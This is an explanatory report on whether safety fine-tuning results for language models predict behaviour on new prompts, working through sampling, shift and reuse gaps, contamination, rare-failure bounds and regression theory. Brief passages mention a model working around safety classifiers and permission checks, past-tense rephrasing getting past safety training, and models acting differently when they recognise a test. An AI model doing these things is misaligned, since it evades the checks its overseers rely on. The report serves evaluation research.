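# Does good performance on safety training data predict safe behaviour elsewhere? Estimating the gap for fine-tuned language models

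## What the gap between training and held-out performance measures

A machine-learning model usually does better on the examples it was trained on than on other examples. Researchers call this difference the generalisation gap. Estimating it is an old problem in statistics, because judging a model by its training examples alone tends to overstate how good it is. The gap also matters for safety, because developers have a finite set of examples for training language models to refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly. They must judge from a model's scores on some prompts how it will behave on others.

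### Fine-tuning and the ways of scoring it

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by further training towards the values in a written constitution. For safety, the examples typically pair an unsafe prompt with a refusal or a harmless answer. According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), such training blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks but also causes false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request. A low failure rate on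 harmful prompts therefore means little on its own, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

Developers usually divide the available examples into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and compare versions of the model on the validation set, for instance to decide how long to train. They use the test set only to compute the final score, after they have chosen a version. An example is held-out if developers used it neither for fitting nor for choosing, so a validation set stops being held-out once it influences a choice.

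Fine-tuning and safety testing usually use different scores. Fine-tuning on example responses lowers a loss, commonly the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each word fragment of the target response. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gives every fragment a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if that probability is 0.5. A behavioural failure rate is the share of prompts on which the model does the wrong thing, such as complying with a harmful request. The loss does not determine the failure rate. A model that refuses in its own words may have a high loss against the reference refusal but a failure rate of zero, and a model with a very low average loss may still comply in full with a few harmful prompts.

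A model does better on the data it was fitted to because fitting selects parameter values that suit those examples. Some of what suits them is general. For example, a request for help with a nerve agent calls for a refusal whoever writes it. The rest is accidental, such as a phrase that one annotator favoured or an example that somebody mislabelled. Fitting both improves performance on the training set, but the accidents do not recur in new examples, so fitting them does not help there.

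### Three gaps

In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 harmful requests, each a direct question in English paired with a refusal. The people who wrote these requests then write 1,000 more in the same style, and a different team writes 1,000 that present similar requests as role-play or as questions about the past. The developer counts how often the fine-tuned model complies.

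| Prompts | Times the model complies | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 training prompts | 10 | T = 1% |
| 1,000 fresh prompts from the same writers | 30 | H = 3% |
| 1,000 role-play and past-tense prompts | 120 | D = 12% |

The total deterioration from the training prompts to the unfamiliar ones splits exactly in two:

D − T = (H − T) + (D − H)

Here H − T is the sampling gap, which arises because the developer fitted the model to a finite sample. D − H is the shift gap, which arises because the prompts are of a different kind. In the example, the total gap of 11 points consists of a 2-point sampling gap and a 9-point shift gap. A developer who saw only the 1% and the 12% might diagnose overfitting and commission thousands more direct questions in English, which would address the sampling gap but might not reduce the larger shift gap.

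*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) provides an example of a small sampling gap. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer harmful instructions with a fixed refusal, mixed in benign instructions, and measured how closely the output overlapped with the target text. The overlap became almost perfect within about 100 training steps, on both training prompts and held-out harmful prompts. This happened just as readily when they replaced the refusal with a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. The small gap therefore shows that the models had learned to give one response to one kind of prompt, but not that they had learned what makes a request harmful. The researchers suspect that behaviour learned so easily is also easy for later fine-tuning to overwrite.

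The identity does not include the reuse gap, which is the failure rate on a newly made, equally difficult copy of a test minus the failure rate on the test that developers have used repeatedly. Suppose a developer tries 40 versions of the model on one suite of 500 prompts and keeps the version with the fewest failures. If every version has a true failure rate of 5%, and luck affects each score independently, the chosen version will fail on about 3% of the prompts in that suite. On a fresh suite, it would fail on about 5%. The two-point gap comes entirely from choosing the version by its score on the first suite, since no test prompts entered the training data.

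Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) set a precedent for dividing the gap into parts in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by following the original procedures, and on one of them, ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They divided the drop into a part due to reuse of the original test set, a part due to a change in distribution, and random error in the new sample. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is evidence against reuse as the main cause, and the researchers attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. "Equally difficult" is therefore the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, because if the new test set is harder, the resulting shift gap can be mistaken for a reuse gap.

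### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: web crawls that pick up benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the problems, fine-tuning sets that include benchmark-like questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise leaderboard scores. String-matching filters can miss paraphrases. The score on a contaminated test can be close to T whatever the true value of H, because the test is partly training data, and the sampling gap then looks smaller than it is.

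Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use "contamination" more broadly and sort it into five types by which remedy fails against each. Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination, in which the item itself has leaked. It does not prevent distributional contamination, in which the items are new but follow a template so familiar from training that the model can bypass the reasoning under test. A refusal suite whose requests all open with the same few phrases would be vulnerable to this. A fresh copy written to the same template might show no reuse gap and would overstate the model's performance as much as the original. Angulo et al. suggest choosing a set of harmless alterations before scoring, such as changed names and numbers, and reporting results with and without them.

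Evidence of contamination is often indirect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which screen prompts for harmful content, and found that performance fell by 57.2 percentage points on novel prompts. The paper treats this drop as a possible sign of contamination, but it could also be a shift gap, because novel prompts may differ from public benchmarks in style and difficulty. A single drop in score is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

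### How large a gap is too large

Even a sound model should show some gap, because training error tends to understate error on new data from the same distribution. The expected size of this understatement is called optimism, and statisticians can calculate it in advance for linear regression. The gap in any single training run varies around that expected value, and the measured gap varies further because H comes from a limited number of prompts. If the true failure rate on fresh prompts were 2%, 19 out of 20 tests of 1,000 prompts would measure a rate between about 1.1% and 2.9%. A gap is a sign of overfitting only when it exceeds a stated expected value by more than this variation would explain.

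Safety scores are awkward material for such a comparison, first of all because the failures are rare. Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts independently and the model fails on none. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^200. Setting the chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

A model that fails on 1.5% of such prompts would show no failures one time in twenty, so 1.5% is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce 15,000 failures. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound. Medical researchers use this method for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless. The usual formula for error bars doesn't work here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point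 out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the width of the error bars shrinks to zero when every item has the same outcome, which suggests a certainty the data don't support. They prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and consider the exact method, which gives the 1.5% bound, somewhat too cautious.

Larger suites help up to a point. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a bound of 0.57% for no failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100. These figures assume independent prompts, but many suites consist of variations on a modest number of templates. With ten prompts to a template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, 200 prompts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 3%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% power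 takes even more data, about 3,700 prompts on each side of the comparison. Most existing suites are therefore too small to reliably detect a sampling gap of half a percentage point, even if it meant that failures were twice as common on fresh prompts as on the training prompts.

Some failures that matter are much rarer than that. Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 200 prompts would find no failures 98% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so testing would miss rare failures even if both sets of queries came from the same distribution. They estimate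 how likely each test query is to elicit the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries to forecast the risk over a larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method is a usable correction for the larger number of queries in deployment, but it assumes that they come from the same distribution as the test queries.

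Another difficulty is that testers often use a second model to count failures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses and obtained failure rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, a range wider than many of the gaps testers want to measure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked model graders against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy in adversarial tests was often close to chance. The human annotators saw only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result is more informative about false alarms than about missed failures. If a grader errs equally often on both sets of prompts, much of the error cancels when one failure rate is subtracted from the other. But unusual prompts produce unusual responses, which a grader may misjudge more often, and part of an apparent shift gap can then be a change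 in the grader's accuracy.

The hardest problem is that safety matters most on inputs nobody sampled. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no upper limit on the failure rate under another without a further assumption linking the two. All the failures might occur on prompts that the test almost never includes but real users send constantly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the world, and cites research in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got round safety fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that worst-case risks are hard to predict with current methods, and that a model may behave differently once it recognises a test.

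With least squares, a statistician can predict how much worse a sound model should do on new data than on its training data. Can anyone predict this gap for a language model fine-tuned to behave safely, and would the prediction help estimate how the model behaves on different kinds of prompts? How much lower must a model score on a new version of a familiar evaluation suite than on the original before the difference shows that developers have fitted the model to the original?

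## Least-squares regression: a gap that can be calculated in advance

Linear regression predicts a numerical response, such as the price of a house, from measured inputs called covariates, such as its floor area and age. The prediction is a weighted sum of the covariates plus a constant called the intercept. The weights and the intercept are the model's coefficients, so a model with p covariates has d = p + 1 coefficients. Statisticians usually choose them by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between the predictions and the observed responses.

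Suppose a statistician uses least squares to fit a linear model to n observations, where each response is a linear function of d covariates plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Even someone who knew the true function would have an expected squared error of σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The fitted model's expected squared error is below σ² on the training data and above σ² on new data, and both differences can be calculated from n, d and σ².

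### Training error and error on new responses

The simplest case has an intercept and no covariates, so the least-squares prediction is the mean of the n responses. Responses lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, which is why the usual estimate of a variance divides by n − 1 rather than n. The expected training error is σ²(n − 1)/n. A new response differs from the sample mean because of its own noise, with variance σ², and the error in the sample mean, with variance σ²/n. The expected squared error on a new response is therefore σ²(n + 1)/n.

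The general case works the same way. Let ε be the vector of the n noise terms, and let P be the projection onto the d-dimensional space of predictions that the coefficients can produce. Least squares applies P to the vector of responses. The true values already lie in that space, so P leaves them unchanged, and the fitted values equal the true values plus Pε.

1. On the training data, the errors are ε − Pε, the part of the noise outside the d-dimensional space. The noise has an expected squared length of σ² in each of n perpendicular directions, and n − d of these directions remain. The expected training error, averaged over the observations, is σ²(n − d)/n.
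2. New responses at the same inputs have fresh noise ε\*, so the errors are ε\* − Pε. The two parts are independent and their expected squared lengths add up to nσ² + dσ². The expected error is σ²(n + d)/n.

Dividing the first result by the second gives the factor by which training error falls short:

(n − d)/(n + d) = (n − p − 1)/(n + p + 1)

The expected prediction error exceeds the expected training error by 2σ²d/n. The noise in d directions counts twice because fitting removes it from the training errors and adds it to the predictions. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike's "final prediction error", from 1969, multiplies the training error by (n + d)/(n − d), the ratio of these two expected errors. *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs* (Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff, 2020) compares it with later alternatives.

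### New inputs make the gap larger

The factor is exact for new responses at the same inputs, as if the same houses went on sale again. It is commonly misstated as relating training error to the error on a validation set, which normally contains different houses. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, separate the two cases, which can be called same-input error and new-input error. For a fine-tuned language model, same-input error would be measured against a second set of reference responses to the training prompts. The sampling gap concerns new prompts, so new-input error is the relevant comparison.

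To calculate it, let X be the table of training covariates, with one row per observation. At a new input x₀, the error in the coefficients adds a variance of σ²x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ to the prediction. If the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution and the model has no intercept, the average of this quantity over training sets and new inputs is σ²d/(n − d − 1). The expected error on new inputs is therefore

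σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1))

Correlations among the covariates do not affect this result. The error at new inputs is larger than the error at the same inputs because a training sample may vary little in some direction. The data then determine the coefficients poorly in that direction, and a new input may lie far along it. The table shows the three errors for 100 observations, in multiples of σ².

| Expected error, n = 100 | d = 20 | d = 80 |
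|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| New responses at the same inputs | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| New inputs | 1.25 | 5.21 |

An intercept changes the last row by well under 0.1%. With 20 coefficients, the misstatement matters little because 1.20 and 1.25 are close. With 80, the factor gives a predicted error nine times the training error, but the expected error on new inputs is 26 times the training error. An analyst who trusted the factor would find a validation error almost three times the prediction and suspect a fault in the model, even though the error is what theory predicts.

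*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2021) expresses the difference as an adjusted count of coefficients. Under its formula, 20 coefficients count as about 23 for predictions at new inputs, and 80 count as about 250. The correction grows steeply as the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations.

Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares the expected new-input error is never smaller than the same-input error, whatever the true function. They also show that this can fail for heavily penalised ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

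### Efron's identity

The two formulas for least squares depend on its geometry, but a more general result lies behind the same-input gap. The statistician Bradley Efron published it in 1986. Let μᵢ be the true mean of response yᵢ, let ŷᵢ be the fitted value, and let yᵢ\* be a new response at the same input. Then

same-input optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the fitted value tends to be high when the response happens to be high. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give a short proof. For a new response,

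E(yᵢ\* − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

There is no cross term, because the new noise is independent of anything computed from the training data. For the training response there is one, since the fitted value depends on that response:

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), and averaging over the n observations gives the identity.

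The proof holds however the fitted values were produced, whether by least squares, a neural network or a hand-drawn curve. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, likewise note that the identity needs no assumptions about the fitted model. It does need squared error, and it concerns new responses at the training inputs.

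The identity also holds for nonlinear models, but the closed form is specific to linear ones. For least squares, the covariance between yᵢ and ŷᵢ is σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of P. Because P projects onto d dimensions, its diagonal entries sum to d, and the identity gives 2σ²d/n, as before. For any other method, dividing the sum of the covariances by σ² gives its effective degrees of freedom, the number of coefficients that a least-squares model with fixed predictors would need to produce the same optimism.

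The effective degrees of freedom can be far from the number of parameters. *Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) gives several examples. Ridge regression has fewer effective degrees of freedom than coefficients because it shrinks the coefficients. Averaging the responses of the k nearest observations involves no coefficients, yet it has n/k degrees of freedom for n observations, because each training response has a weight of 1/k in its own prediction. With 100 observations and k = 5, the optimism equals that of a regression with 20 coefficients. A model that reproduces every training response has n degrees of freedom however well it predicts elsewhere, which limits the measure's use for large networks.

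If the noise is normal and the fitted values vary smoothly with the responses, the degrees of freedom also equal the expected sum of each fitted value's rate of change with respect to its own response. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) applies this to models that are nonlinear in their parameters. The result is again a same-input quantity, suited to a fixed set of inputs with noisy labels.

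When no formula is available, a statistician can estimate the covariances by simulation. Wang and colleagues assume a true mean for every observation, generate many sets of responses around those means, refit the model to each set, and measure how closely each fitted value follows its own response. A developer could in principle do something similar with a language model by collecting many independent sets of numerical ratings for the same prompts and fine-tuning a fresh copy on each set. That would take many training runs, and the estimated gap would apply to new ratings of those prompts rather than to new prompts.

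### Corrections that need no held-out data

Several standard criteria turn the expected gap into an estimate of prediction error. Mallows' Cp, from 1973, adds it directly:

Cp = training error + 2σ̂²d/n

Here σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance, typically from a regression on all the available covariates. A statistician comparing several models computes Cp for each and prefers the model with the lowest value.

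Akaike's information criterion (AIC) applies the same idea to the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data. For regression with unknown noise variance, it equals n log(training error) + 2d, plus a constant. *Estimating prediction error for complex samples* (2017) describes how Efron's theorem extends beyond squared error to a wider class of losses, including the log loss for yes-or-no outcomes, and how it leads to a correction asymptotically equivalent to AIC if the model is correctly specified and its parameters maximise the likelihood.

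AIC relies on a large-sample approximation that becomes inaccurate when d is close to n. Tian and colleagues give a corrected version, AICc, which is exact for normal noise if the model contains the true function. With 100 observations and 20 coefficients, the penalty (including constants) is 142 under AIC and 154 under AICc. With 80 coefficients, it is 262 under AIC and 1,000 under AICc. Cp, AIC and AICc all estimate error at the training inputs. Tian and colleagues cite simulations by Leo Breiman and Philip Spector in which choosing models by Cp led to significant overfitting when the inputs were random.

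Generalised cross-validation comes closer to new-input error. It starts from leave-one-out cross-validation, in which a statistician removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing response, and repeats this for every observation. For least squares, a single fit is enough: dividing each training residual by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of P, gives exactly the error from leaving that observation out. The average of the hᵢ is d/n. Generalised cross-validation replaces each hᵢ with this average:

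estimated error = training error/(1 − d/n)²

In the two examples, this gives 0.80/0.64 = 1.25 and 0.20/0.04 = 5.00, in multiples of σ². The expected errors on new inputs are 1.25 and 5.21, so the estimate is almost exact with 20 coefficients and 4% too low with 80. For Gaussian inputs, an older criterion called Sp removes this discrepancy by multiplying the training error by n(n − 1)/((n − d)(n − d − 1)).

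Neither method requires σ² in advance, but the estimates are noisier as a result, so a correction that is right on average can still be unreliable for a single dataset. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that when there are half as many coefficients as observations, the variance of the estimate is about 16 times what it would be if σ² were known.

### Using the prediction as a test

A statistician can check a model by comparing its validation error with the error that theory predicts from its training error. With 100 observations, 20 coefficients and a training error of 0.80, the prediction for new inputs is about 1.25. The training error varies from sample to sample. If the noise is normal, its standard deviation is √(2/(n − d)) times its mean, or 16% of the mean with 20 coefficients and 32% with 80. A validation error of 1.4 would therefore be unremarkable, but 2.5 would need an explanation.

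One possible explanation is misspecification: the true relationship is not linear in the covariates. The resulting average squared bias at the training inputs, B, adds equally to the expected training error and the same-input error, so their difference is still 2σ²d/n, but their ratio changes. With n = 100, d = 20 and B = 0.5σ², the training error is 1.30σ² and the same-input error is 1.70σ². Multiplying the training error by 1.5, the factor's inverse, gives 1.95σ². Misspecification therefore makes the actual error at the training inputs lower than the factor predicts.

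The effect can reverse on new inputs. Least squares chooses the best linear approximation for the training inputs, and that approximation is usually worse elsewhere. Rosset and Tibshirani call the additional error from this worse approximation excess bias and prove that it is never negative for least squares. In the example, the expected error on new inputs is 1.75σ² plus the excess bias, while generalised cross-validation predicts 2.03σ². The expected error would exceed the prediction only if the excess bias were more than 0.28σ².

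A model can thus be misspecified even when its validation error matches the prediction. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 100 observations and 50 covariates, the excess bias was larger than B itself when the true function was nonlinear. A correction that used the known σ² and assumed no bias did very badly in these nonlinear cases. The version that estimated σ² from the residuals still performed well, because the bias inflated the residuals and so enlarged the correction. This helps in estimating error, but it makes the comparison a weak detector of misspecification, informative mainly when the validation error is well above the prediction.

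### The cost of searching for a model

The other main explanation is that the analyst searched for covariates, and d doesn't count the ones that were tried and dropped. The formula assumes that the analyst fixed the d covariates before looking at the responses. In practice, analysts often try many covariates and keep those that seem to matter. The final model may have few coefficients, but the choice of covariates has also been fitted to the noise in the responses.

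*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) studied best-subset selection, which searches all combinations of covariates for the one that fits best after a fixed penalty for each covariate included. In one simulation with 20 observations and 10 correlated covariates, the procedure kept slightly fewer than 3 coefficients on average but had about 9 effective degrees of freedom.

Tibshirani derived an exact formula for the degrees of freedom added by searching among uncorrelated covariates. Suppose there are 100 observations and 100 such covariates, none related to the response, and the penalty is set to keep every covariate whose estimated coefficient is larger in magnitude than one standard deviation of its noise. The procedure keeps 31.7 covariates on average, all by chance. The formula adds 48.4 degrees of freedom for the search, for a total of about 80. The expected training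 error is 0.20σ² and the expected error on new responses is 1.80σ², the same as for 80 covariates chosen in advance. An analyst who counted only the 32 coefficients kept would multiply 0.20σ² by 132/68 and predict an error of 0.39σ² on new responses, less than a quarter of the actual value.

The lasso also chooses covariates from the data, but its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of covariates it keeps. It penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which shrinks the chosen ones towards zero. This shrinkage reduces the covariance by exactly as much as the search increases it. Best-subset selection does not shrink the coefficients it chooses, so it has no such reduction to offset the search.

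Searching for the best covariates can even add more degrees of freedom than there are coefficients available. Janson and colleagues simulated a problem with two covariates in which the procedure kept only the better one. Both true means were 10,000 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a tiny amount of noise determined which covariate stayed, and each fitted value jumped between zero and about 10,000. The estimated degrees of freedom were about 5,630. They conclude that degrees of freedom can be a poor measure of a model's complexity. The figure is still correct as a measure of optimism, because by definition it gives the size of the same-input gap.

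Using a corrected criterion such as Cp to choose between models introduces a further bias. Cp is an unbiased estimate of error for a model fixed in advance if σ² is known, but the lowest of many Cp values is likely to be low partly by luck, so it tends to underestimate the chosen model's error. Tibshirani and Rosset call this shortfall excess optimism in their 2016 paper of the same name. If each model contains all the covariates of the one before and none of them has any effect, the shortfall corresponds to at most 10 degrees of freedom, however many models there are. Searching all subsets produces a much larger shortfall. For p uncorrelated covariates with no effect, Tibshirani and Rosset cite a rough calculation by Breiman of 0.84pσ², which for 100 covariates is equivalent to 42 uncounted coefficients. Choosing among versions of a language model by their scores on one test suite creates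 a similar bias, the reuse gap.

Specialists have also used degrees-of-freedom counts that leave out the search for covariates. Boosting builds a prediction by adding many simple fits in sequence, often choosing the most useful covariate at each step. In *Comment*, Hastie (2008) compared a proposed formula for boosting's degrees of freedom with the exact values in two examples and found that the formula underestimated them "quite dramatically". *Rejoinder* (2008), the reply by the formula's proposers, agreed that the formula did not account for the search for the best covariate. In *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025) similarly note that if an analyst uses the responses to decide how many covariates to keep, the degrees of freedom must also include that decision.

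A count of the adjusted parameters would omit the corresponding decisions in fine-tuning, such as how long to train, which examples to include and which run to keep.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas require different assumptions, and some are easier to satisfy than others.

- **Noise.** The noise has mean zero and the same variance for every observation, and is uncorrelated between observations. It need not be normal for the same-input formulas.
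- **Model.** The true function is linear in the covariates. Without this, the difference 2σ²d/n survives but the factor does not.
- **Coefficients.** The analyst chose the d coefficients before seeing the responses, there are fewer of them than observations, and no covariate is an exact combination of the others.
- **Independence.** New responses are independent of the training responses. *Unbiased Estimation of Structured Prediction Error* (2023) shows that otherwise the optimism also depends on the covariance between the new responses and the predictions. If the same annotators rate both sets and share their habits across them, that covariance is positive and the measured gap will be smaller than it would be with new annotators.
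- **Input distribution.** The formula for new inputs is exact for Gaussian covariates. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations it was also very accurate for uniformly distributed covariates, but the true error was considerably higher when the covariates had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were common.
- **No shift.** Training and new inputs come from the same distribution. Patil and colleagues extend degrees of freedom to cases in which the input distribution changes, but their method starts from an estimate of the prediction error on the new distribution. The analyst therefore needs data from that distribution first and cannot calculate the shift gap from the training set alone.

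## Networks with more parameters than data: why counting parameters fails

The least-squares formulas require fewer coefficients than observations, but a fine-tuned language model has far more parameters than training examples. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) asks why a model with 100 million or more parameters does not overfit when fine-tuned on a couple of dozen examples. With n = 24 examples and d = 100 million parameters, the factor (n − d)/(n + d) is almost exactly −1, which would make the expected training error negative. Generalised cross-validation would divide the training error by about 17 trillion and predict almost no error. Neither result makes sense, so d cannot be the number of parameters.

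Effective degrees of freedom are the natural replacement, but they run into a different problem when a model fits its training data exactly.

### Every exact fit has n degrees of freedom

A model interpolates its training data if it reproduces every training response, including the noise. Every covariance in Efron's identity is then σ², so the degrees of freedom are n. The same-input optimism is 2σ², because the training error is zero and a new response at the same input differs from the training response only in its noise, which is independent and has variance σ² in each.

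The calculation does not depend on the model's behaviour between the training inputs. One interpolating model might follow the true function closely except in a tiny neighbourhood of each training point, while another swings widely between points, yet both have n degrees of freedom. Patil and colleagues point out that, as the training set grows, a good interpolating model's error on new inputs can approach σ², the lowest possible value, while its error on new responses at the training inputs stays at 2σ².

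Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to predict annotators' harm ratings, and the model memorises every rating, including the mistakes. It would do poorly on a second set of ratings for the same prompts because it would repeat the first annotators' mistakes, but it might still rate new prompts well.

### Double descent

With more covariates than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Ridgeless regression chooses the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Ridge regression approaches this same solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. Ridgeless regression is the same as ordinary least squares when there are fewer covariates than observations.

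Patil and colleagues used ridgeless regression to show what happens on either side of the boundary. They simulated 100 observations of 300 mildly correlated covariates, with a response that was a linear function of the covariates plus a smaller nonlinear term and noise. They ranked the covariates by the size of their true coefficients, fitted models to the first p of them for every p from 1 to 300, and measured the error on 1,000 fresh observations. They repeated this with 500 simulated datasets.

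The error on new inputs fell as p increased, rose steeply as p approached 100, and then fell again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. The model with the lowest error had more than 100 covariates, so it fitted its training data perfectly. The classical degrees of freedom rose linearly with p to 100 and stayed there, so they did not reflect the second fall in error.

The peak in test error comes from noise in the training data. When the number of covariates, p, equals the number of training points, n, usually only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and those coefficients may have to be very large to reproduce the noise. Each further covariate allows more exact fits. The fit with the smallest coefficients spreads the noise over many directions, and a new input is unlikely to line up with the particular combination that reproduces a training point's noise.

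For uncorrelated Gaussian covariates, the effect of the noise alone has a simple formula. Below the boundary, the expected error on new inputs is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), as for least squares. Above it, p and n change places:

σ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1))

With 100 observations, the error is 12.1σ² for 110 covariates but only 1.5σ² for 300. The second descent has a drawback, because choosing small coefficients also shrinks real effects. With 300 uncorrelated covariates and 100 observations, the fitted model misses two-thirds of the variance of a linear signal on average. Whether adding covariates helps overall depends on how much signal they add and how the signal is spread among them.

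Double descent also occurs in nonlinear models. Patil and colleagues grew a single decision tree until it reproduced 2,000 training responses, then averaged the predictions of more and more trees. The error rose as the single tree approached a perfect fit, then fell as they added trees.

Benign overfitting is the extreme case, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and its error on new inputs still approaches the noise variance, σ², as the dataset grows. Overfitting is called tempered if the error above σ² settles at a positive value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. For ridgeless regression, the outcome depends on how the variance of the covariates is distributed across directions. Conditions are favourable when a few high-variance directions carry the signal and very many low-variance directions absorb the noise. A model with zero training error may therefore predict new data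 almost perfectly, uselessly, or anywhere in between.

### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Patil and colleagues repair the measure by changing what it compares. Their version gives the number of coefficients with which least squares would have the same optimism at new inputs, instead of at the training inputs. For Gaussian covariates, this number is the value of d that solves

(error on new inputs − training error)/σ² = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

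The right-hand side grows without limit as d approaches n − 1, so every model has a value between 0 and n − 1. The table shows the definition applied to 100 observations with uncorrelated Gaussian covariates and responses that are pure noise. Errors are in multiples of σ².

| Covariates | Training error | Error on new inputs | Classical degrees of freedom | New-input degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
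| 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 5.21 | 80 | 80 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.11 | 100 | 91 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.50 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 | 100 | 41 |

The new measure gives different values for the last three models, which all have the same value under the classical measure. For an exact fit to 100 noisy observations, the new measure is at least about 38, because the training error is zero and the expected error on new data cannot be below σ².

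The table uses Patil and colleagues' intrinsic version, which replaces the real responses with noise to measure only how well a procedure can fit noise. The emergent version uses the real responses and is usually larger, because it also includes error from failing to capture the true function. Neither version ranks models by quality. On simulated data from a linear model, the best ridge regression predicted better than the best nearest-neighbour average but had many more emergent degrees of freedom.

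To estimate the emergent version from data, an analyst estimates the error on new inputs, for instance by cross-validation, and subtracts the training error. The analyst then chooses a value for σ², for which Patil and colleagues suggest the error of the best available model, and solves the equation for d. The measure therefore cannot predict the sampling gap, because a developer must first measure the failure rate on fresh prompts, at which point the developer already knows the gap. Converting the gap into an equivalent number of coefficients only expresses it in different units.

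### An early attempt with neural networks

In *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, Gao and Jojic (2016) estimated the classical degrees of freedom of small image classifiers without held-out data. This quantity is the sum of the rates at which each predicted probability changes with its corresponding label value. To estimate it, they represented each training label as a row of zeros and ones, trained a network, added random noise scaled by 0.00001 to every label, and trained the network again from the same random seed. One extra training run was enough for a usable estimate.

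For logistic regression, where the degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters, the method gave values very close to that number. A network with nine parameters, trained to report whether two binary inputs differ, had four degrees of freedom. Larger networks, with one to four hidden layers and trained on 5,000 simulated examples, had roughly one degree of freedom for every 100 parameters. Among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. Penalising large weights also reduced the degrees of freedom sharply.

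Gao and Jojic then added twice the degrees of freedom to the training error, as AIC does with the number of parameters, and compared the result with five-fold cross-validation. They used the simulated data and two standard sets of 50,000 training images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.985 and 0.994. When they added twice the number of parameters instead, it was between −0.67 and −0.95, so ordinary AIC ranked the networks in close to reverse order.

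This is good evidence against counting parameters and weaker evidence for the corrected formula. A rank correlation shows that a criterion puts models in the right order, but not that it gives the right size for the gap. The formula still estimates only the same-input gap, and if a network reproduced every label exactly, the estimate would again depend only on the size of the dataset. The networks were also simple by current standards, and they were trained to classify images, either from scratch or after a short pretraining stage on the same images, whereas fine-tuning starts from a language model that has already learned most of what it needs.

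### Fine-tuning as ridge regression

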